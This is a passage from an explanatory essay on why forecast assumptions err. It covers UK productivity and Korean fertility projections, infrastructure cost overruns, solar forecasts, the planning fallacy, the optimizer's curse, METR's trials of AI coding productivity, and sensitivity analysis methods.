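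Breeders did not spread as the scenarios described. France closed Superphénix, the largest one built, in the late 1990s, before breeders were due to become commercially available in the scenarios, and they still supply only a tiny share of the world's electricity. This doesn't show that the $3 advantage was wrong, since politics, safety and construction costs also affect whether anyone builds a reactor. The study left politics out of its models, and changing the assumed uranium price could not have shown how much that omission affected the forecast.

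## How often have assumed values proved optimistic?

The IIASA study was a single forecast, and people remember it because it went wrong. To learn how often assumed values fail, it helps to track one parameter through every edition of a recurring forecast, or to collect many separate forecasts of the same kind.

### Productivity in the UK

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) produces the British government's official economic forecasts, normally twice a year. A key parameter in these forecasts is the trend growth rate of productivity, which is how much more the economy can produce from an hour of work each year. Faster productivity growth brings in more tax.

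UK productivity grew by an average of 2.2% a year in the decade before the 2008 financial crisis and 0.5% in the decade after it, according to the Resolution Foundation's *Trend setters* (2025). The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) repeatedly forecast a recovery that didn't come. It lowered its assumed growth rate twice in 2016, then by another 0.6 percentage points in November 2017, the largest single cut according to the Resolution Foundation. By March 2025 the assumed rate had fallen to 1¼%, from about 2.2% ten years earlier. The OBR acknowledged in *Alternative scenarios for trend productivity* (2025) that its successive forecasts had "proven to be too optimistic". In November 2025 it cut the rate again, to 1.0%, because the economy had not rebounded from recent shocks as expected.

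The OBR's cuts each looked small, but they added up. In 2016, for example, it lowered its forecast of annual growth for 2017 to 2020 by 0.2 percentage points. City AM calculated that the OBR had by then cut its forecast of total productivity growth between 2010 and 2020 by 7.5 points. The US Congressional Budget Office had cut its own forecast by 9 points, so the problem wasn't limited to Britain.

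Changes in other forecasts can offset the effect of a wrong growth rate on the budget. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2025) estimated that the November cut alone would have reduced tax revenue in 2029–30 by about £16 billion. But the OBR also raised its forecasts of inflation and earnings, and before counting any new policies, it expected £16 billion more revenue overall than it had in March.

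The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published in October, forecasts that productivity growth will slow to 0.7% in 2027 because of high energy prices and recover to 1.1% by 2031. Annual borrowing could end up £40 billion higher if growth is half a percentage point lower than this, or £50 billion lower if it is half a point higher.

Meanwhile, the measured outcome changed in September 2026, when the Office for National Statistics (ONS) published new estimates of how many hours people work. The old estimates implied that, in several years, full-time employees took less annual leave than the legal minimum. The ONS now assumes that everyone takes all the leave they are entitled to, so it estimates that the same output took fewer hours. Estimated productivity growth between 2010 and 2024 therefore rose from 0.4% a year to 1.0%. An assumption of 2.2% for those years would have been 1.8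 percentage points too high on the old figures and 1.2 points too high on the new ones.

The revision could even mean that the OBR's latest cut was too large. Productivity in the third quarter of 2026 was 8.8% above its 2019 average on the new measure and 3.4% above it on the old one (ONS, 2026). The new figure implies growth of about 1.2% a year, slightly faster than the 1.0% the OBR had settled on a year earlier. *Navigating in the fog*, by the think tank IPPR, had argued before that cut that the OBR should wait because the data were so noisy.

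But the new measure also relies on an unverified assumption, that workers take all their leave, and some surely don't. It also makes little difference to output per worker, which the OBR considers the figure that matters for earnings and tax revenue. Output per worker grew by 0.7% a year between 2010 and 2024 on the new measure, compared with 0.6% on the old one.

### Fertility in South Korea

Population forecasters have to assume a total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime if current birth rates at each age stayed the same. A population needs a rate of about 2.1 to replace itself without migration. South Korea's rate fell from 1.24 in 2015 to 0.72 in 2023. The national statistics office published four long-range projections during this decline, and in the central version of each, it assumed that fertility would eventually recover.

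| Published | Rate in the starting year | Rate assumed later |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1.24 (2015) | 1.38 by 2050 |
| 2019 | 1.05 (2017) | 1.27 by 2040 |
| 2021 | 0.84 (2020) | 1.21 by 2046 |
| 2023 | 0.78 (2022) | 1.08 by 2050 |

The statisticians lowered the assumed long-run rate in each new projection. Between the 2016 and 2023 projections, they cut it by 0.30, but the starting rate fell by 0.46. The assumed recovery therefore grew from 0.14 to 0.30.

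The difference between fertility rates of 1.38 and 1.08 matters more with each generation. At a steady 1.38, a generation of 1,000 people would have about 657 children and 432 grandchildren. At 1.08, it would have about 514 and 265. A pension system designed for the higher rate would therefore have almost 40% fewer contributors in the third generation than planned.

In the central version of its 2008 projections, the UN assumed that fertility in every country would eventually converge on 1.85 children per woman, although South Korea's was then about 1.2. The UN has since allowed the eventual level to differ between countries.

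Demographers had a good reason to expect some recovery. The annual fertility rate falls when women postpone having children and tends to rise again once they stop postponing, as had happened in Europe. *The End of "Lowest-Low" Fertility?* (Goldstein, Sobotka and Jasilioniene, 2009) counted 21 countries with rates below 1.3 in 2003 and only five in 2008. Forecasters who assumed a rebound for South Korea at that time were following the best evidence available, though Italy and Spain have since dropped below 1.3 again.

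Nobody can yet check the fertility rate that Korean statisticians assumed for 2050, and their short-term forecasts, once too high, have recently been too low. The 2023 projection had fertility falling to 0.68 in 2024 and 0.65 in 2025, but it rose to 0.75 in 2024, the first increase in nine years, and rose again in 2025. The record so far shows that the statisticians expected a recovery too early and from too high a level, but not whether they were wrong to expect one.

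### Large projects

The builders of a railway or a dam have to estimate its cost and construction time, and within a decade or two researchers can compare both estimates with the result. Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher, has spent much of his career collecting these comparisons.

*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the final, inflation-adjusted construction costs of 258 transport projects in 20 countries with the estimates at the time of the decision to build. The estimates were too low in 86% of cases. Final costs were on average 45% above the estimate for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. Estimates did not improve over the seventy years that the projects spanned.

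In *Should We Build More Large Dams?*, Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2014) found a similar pattern in the costs and schedules of 245 dams. About three quarters cost more than planned, and eight in ten took longer. The average delay was 44% of the planned time. Costs averaged 96% over the estimate, but the median overrun was only 27%, because a few very large overruns raised the average. A government building one dam should probably expect an overrun closer to the median, but the average matters more to a bank lending for fifty of them.

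Flyvbjerg's collection later grew to more than 16,000 projects of many kinds. Flyvbjerg and Gardner (2023) report in *How Big Things Get Done* that 47.9% of these came in at or under budget, so about 52% overran on cost. Only 8.5% met both their budget and their schedule, and 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits. The average cost overrun depended heavily on the type of project. It was 120% for nuclear power stations and 1% for solar farms.

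Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking Fake News in a Post-Truth Era*, object to the way Flyvbjerg measures overruns because projects often change after the decision to build. If a city approves a tram line with ten stops and later adds four, some of the extra cost pays for the added stops, and the original estimate may have been accurate for the original line. Measuring from the signing of the construction contract usually gives a smaller overrun. Flyvbjerg answers that the early estimate is the one that persuaded the city to build. The early estimate seems the right baseline for judging the decision, but the objection is fair if the question is whether engineers can price what they are asked to build.

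### Solar power

Assumptions about the growth of solar power have proved pessimistic instead. The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, publishes a *World Energy Outlook* every year. For more than a decade, its main scenarios assumed far too little growth.

In 2009, when the world had 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, the IEA projected 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that level in 2016 (*The Economist*, 2024, *Sun Machines*) and had 1,419 gigawatts by 2023. The projection implied average growth of about 12% a year, but actual growth to 2023 averaged about 34%. Even Greenpeace, which was campaigning for solar power, projected only 921 gigawatts by 2030.

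The error came from the assumed growth in annual installations. Going from 23 gigawatts to 244 by 2030 required adding only about 11 gigawatts a year, but the world added about 17 in 2010 alone. The IEA updated the starting point in later editions, but many of them kept the assumption that annual additions would stay roughly flat.

The error has become smaller but has not disappeared. In its 2023 edition, the agency expected the world to add about 500 gigawatts in 2030 under governments' stated policies, but the world added roughly 550 in 2024.

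Forecasters were also too pessimistic about how quickly solar power would get cheaper. *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar installations would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was 2.6% a year and none was above 6%, but the cost actually fell by 15% a year. Over ten years, a 15% annual fall reduces the cost by 80%, compared with 23% at the average projected rate.

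The IEA defends its low solar figures by saying that its scenarios are not forecasts. The main scenario in the 2009 edition assumed that governments would keep their existing policies, but many later introduced generous support for solar power, which explains part of the gap. The scenario was still a poor guide for anyone deciding in 2010 whether to build a gas-fired power station, because they needed to know how much solar power there would be. The low solar figure made the plant's prospects look too good by making future demand for gas look larger.

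### What these records can show

South Korea has had the lowest fertility rate of any sizeable country, and the solar projections are famous for being wrong. Anyone looking for persistent errors will find these two cases first and is less likely to find an agency whose projections were about right. Chance alone would also produce some examples. If 200 agencies each published five forecasts, and every forecast was equally likely to be too high or too low, about six agencies would be too high all five times. A writer who found only those six could make forecasters look biased when they were not.

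These two records show that an error can persist through many editions, in either direction, even when the forecasters are competent and can see their earlier misses, but they don't show how common such errors are. The 2,905 solar projections also provide little evidence of frequency, since they all concern one technology in one decade. If solar costs had fallen slowly for some unexpected reason, most of those projections might have looked accurate.

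The OBR's record is better in one respect, because nobody chose which forecasts to examine. The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) explains that the law requires the office to assess its past forecasts at least once a year, whether they did well or badly. The record supports the claim that the OBR usually set this parameter too high during its first fifteen years, though new data may change the results for the later forecasts. But two forecasts made six months apart cover mostly the same years. A long run of misses may therefore reflect one mistake, such as failing to see how long the slowdown after 2008 would last, so it would be wrong to count it as thirty independent mistakes.

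The conditions attached to a forecast can also push its errors in one direction. The OBR's central forecast assumes no new shocks, but the OBR notes that shocks such as the Covid pandemic tend to do more harm than favourable surprises do good. Suppose normal growth is 1.5%, but a shock reduces it to −3.5% in one year out of ten. Average growth is then 1%. A forecaster who assumes 1.5% every year will be right nine times out of ten, but the forecast for the size of the economy after ten years will usually be too high. The solar scenarios were too low for a similar reason, because they left out new policies, most of which favoured solar power.

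Flyvbjerg's data are the strongest evidence of how often estimates prove optimistic. They cover many separate projects in different countries and decades, and each estimate could have been too high or too low. If overruns and underruns had been equally likely, 258 projects would almost never have produced an overrun rate as high as 86%. The sample isn't random, though, since it includes only projects whose records someone kept and was willing to share. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues thought this probably made cost performance look better than it was, because owners of badly run projects have more reason to withhold the figures.

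The frequency also depends heavily on which projects are counted, which is why it was 86% in the transport study and about 52% in the larger collection. A planner with a new railway can reasonably start from the transport figure. There is no comparable collection for judging an assumed growth rate in a model of a new technology, and neither percentage is a good substitute for one.

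## Why do assumed values err on the favourable side?

The transport records show that planners usually underestimate costs, but not why. The remedy depends on the reason. Better data would help a planner who made an honest mistake, but not one who knew the likely cost and wrote down a lower figure.

Assumed values err on the favourable side for four reasons, which can all affect the same forecast. Even honest people underestimate how long their own work will take. Decision-makers tend to choose options whose estimates happen to be too favourable, promoters gain by making a project look cheap, and analysts copy old values without checking them.

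### The planning fallacy

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy" for people's tendency to believe that their own project will go to plan even though they know that most similar projects ran late. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) reports five studies that tested this.

Researchers phoned 37 psychology students who were finishing their honours theses at a Canadian university and asked each to predict when they would hand the thesis in. Each student then gave one date assuming that everything went as well as it possibly could and another assuming that everything went as poorly as it possibly could. The course coordinator recorded when the theses arrived.

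| | Average days after the call | Students who had finished by their date |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 11% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 30% |
| Everything goes poorly | 48.6 | 49% |
| Actual | 55.5 | |

The averages leave out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later, so the real average delay was longer. Half the students missed even the dates they had predicted for everything going poorly.

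To test whether students make optimistic predictions only to impress the interviewer, the researchers asked 104 students about tasks they meant to finish within a week. They told some of them that the study would compare their predictions with the results. Those students were just as optimistic as the others. Academic tasks took 10.7 days on average instead of the predicted 5.8, and tasks such as fixing a bicycle took 9.2 instead of 5.0. The students were on average 74% certain of meeting their academic predictions, but met only 37% of them.

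The predictions were still informative. Students who expected to finish their theses later than others generally did finish later (the correlation was 0.77). Multiplying every prediction by 1.6 would have made them about right on average.

In another study, students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish a piece of coursework. About 71% of their thoughts concerned their plans, 7% concerned past experience and 3% concerned possible problems. This fits the idea that people imagine how the work will go and forget how it usually goes. However, students who finished on time had not mentioned the past significantly more often than those who finished late. In a further experiment, which gives better evidence, the bias disappeared when researchers had students connect their past experience with the new prediction. People predicting somebody else's completion time even overestimated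 it.

*Backward planning* lists later studies that found the same underestimation in personal, academic and work-related tasks. A railway project involves thousands of people over many years, so we can't use these experiments to estimate how much of its overrun comes from the planning fallacy. But they show that people can make large, one-sided errors while trying to be accurate.

### The optimizer's curse

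Even if every estimate is unbiased, people who choose the best-looking option will on average be disappointed. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

Picking the option with the highest estimated value tends to produce an overestimate, even if each estimate is unbiased. For example, a company might be choosing between five wind farm sites, each really worth £10 million, and estimate each site's value with a standard error of £1 million. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest estimate will be £11.16 million on average, so the company will expect £1.16 million too much from the site it picks. The highest estimate will be too high unless all five errors are negative, which has a 1 in 32 chance of happening.

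This bias grows with the number of options. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook passage in which the winner among three equal options looks 0.85 standard errors better than it is, and the winner among thirty looks about 2 standard errors better. Real differences between the options reduce the bias, because the best one is then more likely to be chosen on merit. With three options whose true values are one standard error apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 standard errors, and the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. At three standard errors apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%.

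The company's mistake was to put £11.16 million in the budget. It had no better way to choose its site, and the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) stresses in *The optimizer's curse* that the decision itself isn't the mistake.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is what the company would expect a site to be worth before studying it. If the true values and the errors are both normally distributed,

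revised estimate = prior mean + w × (estimate − prior mean)

w = s²/(s² + e²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the true values among sites of this kind, and e is the standard error of the estimate. In the example the sites are identical, so s and w are both 0, and every revised estimate is £10 million, which is correct.

More realistically, suppose that true values vary around £10 million with a standard deviation of £1 million, so w is one half. The highest of five estimates then averages £11.64 million. The formula shrinks this to £10.82 million, which is the average true value of the chosen site.

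Shrinking can also change the choice if some estimates are more precise than others. A site estimated at £12 million with a standard error of £0.5 million shrinks to £11.6 million. A site estimated at £13 million with a standard error of £2 million shrinks to £10.6 million, so the company should prefer the first site.

Several readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that the prior is hard to find. Its mean and spread are themselves unverified, and the company usually sees only estimates, whose spread mixes real differences with errors. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compared several corrections for businesses that run an experiment and adopt the version that performs best, and found that none was best in every setting. The uncorrected estimate had the least bias when the versions' true values differed a lot. When they were similar, choosing the winner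 with part of the data and estimating its value with the rest worked better.

These corrections also may not remove an error that all the options share. If the company assumed too high a price for electricity, it will overvalue all five sites, and a prior calculated from the same price will also be too high.

### Incentives

Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl studied 258 transport projects and argued that costs overran because promoters had deliberately understated them to get the projects approved. Flyvbjerg calls this strategic misrepresentation.

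"Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects: Error or Lie?" concludes that deliberate misrepresentation best explains low cost estimates, because the other explanations don't fit the record. If imperfect methods caused the errors, estimates should have been too high about as often as too low, and should have improved as the methods did. But most were too low, and they had not improved in seventy years. If honest optimism caused the errors, professionals should eventually have learned from them. Promoters, however, have a reason to keep giving low figures, because a project that looks cheap is more likely to win approval and somebody else usually pays for the overrun.

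*Ethics and Advocacy in Forecasting for Public Policy* (Wachs, 1990) contains some direct evidence from interviews with people who had worked on American public transport projects. Planners, engineers and economists told Wachs that they had repeatedly revised their forecasts because the results didn't satisfy their superiors.

One weak step in the argument by elimination is the claim that honest forecasters would have learned from their mistakes. In a classroom survey by Buehler and colleagues, students said they had finished about two thirds of their previous projects later than expected, yet students in the researchers' experiments were still optimistic about their next project. Forecasters who repeated a mistake for seventy years were therefore not necessarily being deceitful.

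The case for deception also rests on the claim that honest errors would be equally common in both directions. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) pointed out in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls – Deception or selection?* that this holds for all the projects a government considers, but not for those it builds. If low estimates help projects win approval, approved projects will tend to have estimates that were too low, even if nobody lied. This is the optimizer's curse. In the wind farm example, the winning estimate was too favourable 97% of the time, so an overrun rate of 86% is possible without deceit. Deception and selection both require governments to favour projects that look cheap, so showing that they do can't settle which explanation is right.

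Critics also object that cost records can't show what anyone intended. Flyvbjerg later gave more weight to honest error. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2009), which he wrote with Garbuio and Lovallo, treats optimism and misrepresentation as complementary explanations. Both together seem more plausible than either alone, but nobody has a good estimate of how much each contributes.

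Incentives can also push estimates the other way. A department that expects the finance ministry to cut its request has a reason to ask for too much.

### Values that nobody rechecks

Analysts sometimes adopt a value for a good reason, and others keep using it after the reason has gone. The outdated value is optimistic if it was too favourable at the start or if conditions have since got worse. When two large US mortgage firms collapsed in 2008, their regulator was still using old default data in its stress tests. An outdated value can also make forecasts too low, as the assumption that annual solar installations would stay flat did.

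The paper that named the optimizer's curse misstated the average disappointment for three options one standard error apart, giving it as 0.22 standard errors instead of 0.54. The error came from a faulty simulation, and Smith and Winkler published a correction in 2007 after a consultant pointed it out. Anyone still using the original figure would underestimate the effect by more than half.

People may also fail to notice a wrong value even when they work with it every day. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial of 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours each, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for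 each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

| | Change in completion time when developers could use AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast beforehand | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The confidence interval for the measured slowdown was 2% to 39%. The developers judged reasonably well which tasks would take longest, but they wrongly believed that AI saved them time, and finishing the study barely changed their minds. If their employers had asked how much time AI saved, they would have said 20%, and probably nobody would have questioned it.

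Becker and colleagues warned against generalizing from this result. The developers knew their projects extremely well, and the projects were large and had strict quality standards, which left less room for AI to help. The study also used AI tools from early 2025.

METR's (2026) follow-up, begun in August 2025, shows how quickly such a result can go out of date. It included ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers now took 18% less time when they could use AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero effect.

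METR thinks these figures are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and a drop in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made recruitment harder. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they were holding back some tasks in case they had to do them without AI.

This matters most if developers hold back the tasks that AI helps with most. Say a developer has eight two-hour tasks on which AI saves 10%, and two twenty-hour tasks that AI cuts to two hours each. AI saves 67% of the total time, but if the developer submits only the short tasks, the trial will measure 10%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* tries to adjust for such selection and gets a speedup of 20%, compared with about 6% in the trial overall. However, it deliberately leans toward high values and doesn't offer 20% as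 a best guess.

Users report much larger gains. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, which would mean 67% less time. Median estimates for the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, perhaps because people also use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and they may have been unusually keen on AI.

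The 19% slowdown is no longer a sensible value for uplift in a model of AI progress, but the trials don't supply a reliable replacement. Even people who look up the newer result can misread it. The follow-up changed the estimate for the original developers from 19% more time to 18% less, but *Vibe Coding*, a review published in August 2026, described the estimate as "essentially unchanged". The reviewers may have overlooked the minus sign.

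### Reference-class forecasting

Flyvbjerg's remedy for optimistic estimates is reference-class forecasting, which he developed from a proposal by Kahneman and Tversky. The forecaster finds finished projects similar to the new one, works out how far their results differed from the original estimates, and adjusts the new estimate by a similar amount. The essay *Planning Fallacy* recommends the same approach for everyday tasks and advises readers to ignore whatever seems special about the new project.

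In 2004 Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI quantified this for the UK Department for Transport in *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning*. They recommended adding 40% to a railway's estimated cost for an even chance of staying within budget, or 57% for an 80% chance. A railway estimated at £400 million would therefore need a budget of £560 million or £628 million.

A forecaster can add a percentage based on earlier overruns without knowing what caused them, because past results already include the effects of forgotten delays, lucky winners and dishonest estimates. Adding the full percentage and also adjusting for the optimizer's curse would therefore correct part of the error twice. But a promoter who knows that the ministry will add 40% can submit a lower figure, so somebody independent also has to check the original estimate.

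The students who stopped being optimistic once they connected the past with their predictions did something similar on a small scale. *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) tested the method on data from real projects. It predicted both cost and duration more accurately than the usual methods, including computer simulation. But such a test can include only projects with a usable reference class, so it doesn't show how well the method works for something new.

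The METR trial illustrates the problem. Two earlier experiments had found that AI sped up coding tasks by 21% and 56%. A forecaster who averaged these as a reference class would have predicted about 38%, almost exactly what the experts predicted. But those experiments used artificial tasks, such as writing a basic web server, whereas METR's developers worked on projects averaging over a million lines of code. This difference looks important now, but it would have been hard to know beforehand how much it mattered.

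A forecaster estimating the cost of the first commercial fusion power station has an even harder choice of class. Nuclear power stations are one option, and their average overrun is 120%. Large experimental machines are another, but there are few of them and they never had to sell electricity. The forecaster can at least try several classes and compare the results. If the station would be worth building with a 50% overrun but not with a 120% overrun, the assumed overrun is a key parameter, and the choice of class largely determines it.

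## How can a forecaster find out which parameters matter?

When only one number is in doubt, like the cost overrun for the fusion power station, a forecaster can easily check whether it matters. But many models have dozens of uncertain numbers, and a forecaster has time to research only a few. Guessing which ones matter is unreliable because each input's effect depends on the model's equations and on the values of the other inputs. Forecasters can measure these effects with sensitivity analysis.

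### Five steps

Suppose a forecaster wants to know how long it will take AI systems to reach a time horizon long enough for a certain job. If the doubling time stays constant at D months, the wait is Y = nD months, where n is the number of doublings still needed. Starting from 16 hours, the job could require anywhere from five doublings (512 hours) to nine (8,192 hours), and each doubling could take from three to seven months. For simplicity, every value in each range is equally likely, and n and D are independent.

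1. Choose the output. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019), in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, recommend starting from a particular question, because an input can be crucial to one output and irrelevant to another. Here n affects how long the wait will be, but it has no effect on what the time horizon will be in 2030.
2. List the uncertain inputs. Any input left off the list keeps a single value, so the analysis can't reveal its effect.
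3. Give each input a range, and decide how likely the different values in that range are.
4. Pick a random value for every input, run the model, and repeat this thousands of times.
5. Work out how much of the spread in the results comes from each input.

After step 4, the forecaster knows how uncertain the forecast is. In this example, the wait averages 35 months with a standard deviation of 10, and could be anywhere from 15 to 63 months. Saltelli and colleagues call this part uncertainty analysis and reserve "sensitivity analysis" for step 5, which shows where the uncertainty comes from.

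### Moving one input at a time

Many analysts vary one input at a time instead of sampling at random. They set every input to its central value, move one to its lowest and highest values, put it back, and go on to the next. They often show the results in a tornado plot, a bar chart with the longest bar at the top.

| | Shortest wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| Move only D (n = 7) | 21 months | 49 months |
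| Move only n (D = 5) | 25 months | 45 months |
| Move both | 15 months | 63 months |

With this method, the analyst correctly finds that the doubling time D matters more than the number of doublings n. But the estimated range for the wait is 21 to 49 months, and about one in six of the random samples falls outside it. The analyst never tried a long doubling time together with a large number of doublings.

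The gap gets worse as the number of inputs grows. With three inputs, the possible combinations form a cube with the central values in the middle. Moving one input at a time never leaves the largest sphere that fits inside the cube, and that sphere fills about half of it. With ten inputs, Saltelli and colleagues note, the equivalent sphere fills only 0.25% of the cube. Missing the corners does no harm if the model is linear, because a change in one input then always has the same effect, whatever the others are.

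In other models, the method can miss an effect completely. For example, a hospital loses power only if the mains supply and the backup generator fail at the same time. An analyst who switches off only the mains, and then only the generator, would see no loss of power in either case and conclude that neither matters.

Changing several inputs at once isn't enough if they all move in step. The IIASA team doubled every electricity cost together, which kept the costs in the same order and hid how much the results depended on that order.

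### Dividing up the variance

Global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs independently over their whole ranges. Its most common form measures spread by the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025) explains it using the law of total variance:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y|Xᵢ]) + E[Var(Y|Xᵢ)]

E[Y|Xᵢ] is the average output when the input Xᵢ has a particular value and all the others vary. Var(E[Y|Xᵢ]) therefore measures how much that average moves as Xᵢ changes, and E[Var(Y|Xᵢ)] is the variance that would remain, on average, if the forecaster learned the true value of Xᵢ. The first-order index of Xᵢ is

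Sᵢ = Var(E[Y|Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

It is the fraction of the variance that the forecaster could expect to remove by learning the value of Xᵢ, if the inputs are independent.

We can calculate this by hand for Y = nD. When all values in a range are equally likely, the variance is the square of the range's width divided by 12, so n and D each have a variance of 16/12, or 4/3. For a given D, the average wait is 7D because n averages 7. The variance of 7D is 49 × 4/3 = 65.3. For a given n, the average wait is 5n, which has a variance of 25 × 4/3 = 33.3. The total variance of Y is 100.4, so D accounts for about 65% of it and n for 33%.

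The other 2% comes from the interaction between n and D, because the effect of D depends on n. One more month of doubling time adds nine months to the wait if the job requires nine doublings, but only five months if it requires five.

The total index includes these interactions:

Tᵢ = E[Var(Y|X₋ᵢ)] / Var(Y)

Here X₋ᵢ means every input except Xᵢ. The total index is the fraction of the variance that would remain, on average, if the forecaster learned the value of every input except Xᵢ. It is 67% for D and 35% for n. The two indices add up to more than 100% because the interaction between D and n counts toward both.

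The two indices are almost the same for Y = nD, but they differ greatly for the hospital. Suppose the mains and the generator each fail on 10% of stormy nights, independently. Each then has a total index of 91% but a first-order index of only 9%, because learning that the mains will fail tells us little unless we also know whether the generator will. *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) treats an input as having no influence only if its total index is close to zero. A forecaster can safely give such an input a fixed value.

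*Is VARS more intuitive and efficient than Sobol' indices?* (2020) describes variance-based indices as the recommended practice, but they can take a lot of computing. According to *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (2026), a widely used method requires N(p + 2) model runs, where p is the number of inputs and N is the size of the basic random sample. With N = 1,000 and 33 inputs, as many as in the AI Futures Project's model, that makes 35,000 runs, which would take four years if each run took an hour. Moving one input at a time would take 67 runs.

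*A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that needs only one random sample of runs. The analyst plots the output against one input and fits a smooth curve through the points. The variance of the curve's height across the sample, divided by the output's total variance, estimates that input's first-order index. The analyst can reuse the same runs for every other input.

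### What published analyses do

To see how researchers do this in practice, Saltelli and colleagues searched for journal articles from 2012 to 2017 that mentioned sensitivity analysis, models and uncertainty in their title, abstract or keywords. They found about 6,000 and took the twenty most cited in each of 19 fields. Removing irrelevant articles and duplicates across fields left 280.

Researchers varied one input at a time in 34% of these articles and varied the inputs together in 41%. The other 25% contained no sensitivity analysis or didn't make the method clear. Over 70% of the articles in immunology and microbiology used a global method, compared with about 10% in pharmacology and toxicology.

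*Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017 preprint) found 57 articles that had moved one input at a time in a clearly nonlinear model, and another 125 that were unclear about their method or about whether the model was linear. The share of inadequate analyses is 20% if only the 57 are counted and 65% if the unclear articles are included.

Saltelli and colleagues classified methods without rerunning the models, so they can't say how many of these articles ranked their inputs wrongly. Moving one input at a time can still give the right order, as the example with n and D shows. Several of the reviewers also work on global methods. On the other hand, the review covered the most cited articles, which other researchers are likely to copy, and ordinary practice may well be worse.

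*Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026) found a similar pattern in 131 articles on real options, the study of how much the ability to postpone or change an investment is worth. Most of the articles varied one input at a time or included no sensitivity analysis.

Researchers have understandable reasons to prefer the simpler method. If only one input has changed, it must have caused the change in the output, and a model is less likely to crash when the other inputs stay at familiar values. Saltelli and colleagues also suggest a less respectable reason, that an honest analysis may give an embarrassingly wide range of results. A client who has paid for a cost-benefit study may not want to hear that the project could produce a large gain or a large loss.

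### The ranges are assumptions too

Suppose the forecaster becomes more confident about the doubling time and narrows its range from 3–7 months to 4–6.

| Share of the variance | D from 3 to 7 | D from 4 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time, D | 65.0% | 32.6% |
| Number of doublings, n | 33.2% | 66.5% |
| Interaction | 1.8% | 0.9% |

Now n matters twice as much as D, although neither the equation nor the central values have changed. This is correct if the forecaster had good evidence for the narrower range. But a forecaster who was merely overconfident would get the same table and study n, when the main risk might be a doubling time of seven months. Overconfidence about a parameter therefore makes it look less important, so the forecaster is less likely to check it.

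*Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (2018) cites earlier work in which changing the inputs' assumed distributions changed their ranking. Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty*, suggest starting with a wide range for each input, with values near the best estimate most likely. The analyst then changes these distributions and checks whether the indices stay about the same. If the ranking keeps changing, the analyst should probably report that instead of a single ranking.

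People can also choose ranges that suit their interests. Saltelli and colleagues observe that companies facing regulation tend to exaggerate uncertainty, because doubt about a harm is a reason to delay regulation, and that regulators tend to understate uncertainty. They recommend asking how the modellers arrived at each range, as part of a wider check they call sensitivity auditing.

The inputs may not be independent either. Jackson and colleagues modelled how air pollution affects the number of strokes, using a curve with four parameters. All four had been fitted to the same data, so changing one alone could have produced a curve that didn't fit the data. The researchers varied the four as a group and treated the whole curve as one uncertain input.

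### What the model leaves out

No sensitivity analysis can detect a mechanism that is missing from the model. If each doubling takes 10% longer than the last, seven doublings that start at five months take 47 months instead of 35. If each takes 10% less time, they take 26 months. This 21-month difference is about as large as the effect of moving n from 5 to 9, but the table above attributes no variance to changes in doubling time because the formula has no term for them.

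The forecaster could add such a term and repeat the analysis, but would first have to think of it. Varying the inputs can at least expose mistakes in the existing model. Saltelli and colleagues say that a global analysis usually reveals errors, because it runs the model on combinations of inputs that nobody has tried before.

### Scoring the evidence behind each input

A range doesn't show how good the evidence behind it is. Two inputs could both range from 3 to 7, one because researchers measured it many times and got varying results, and the other because someone guessed.

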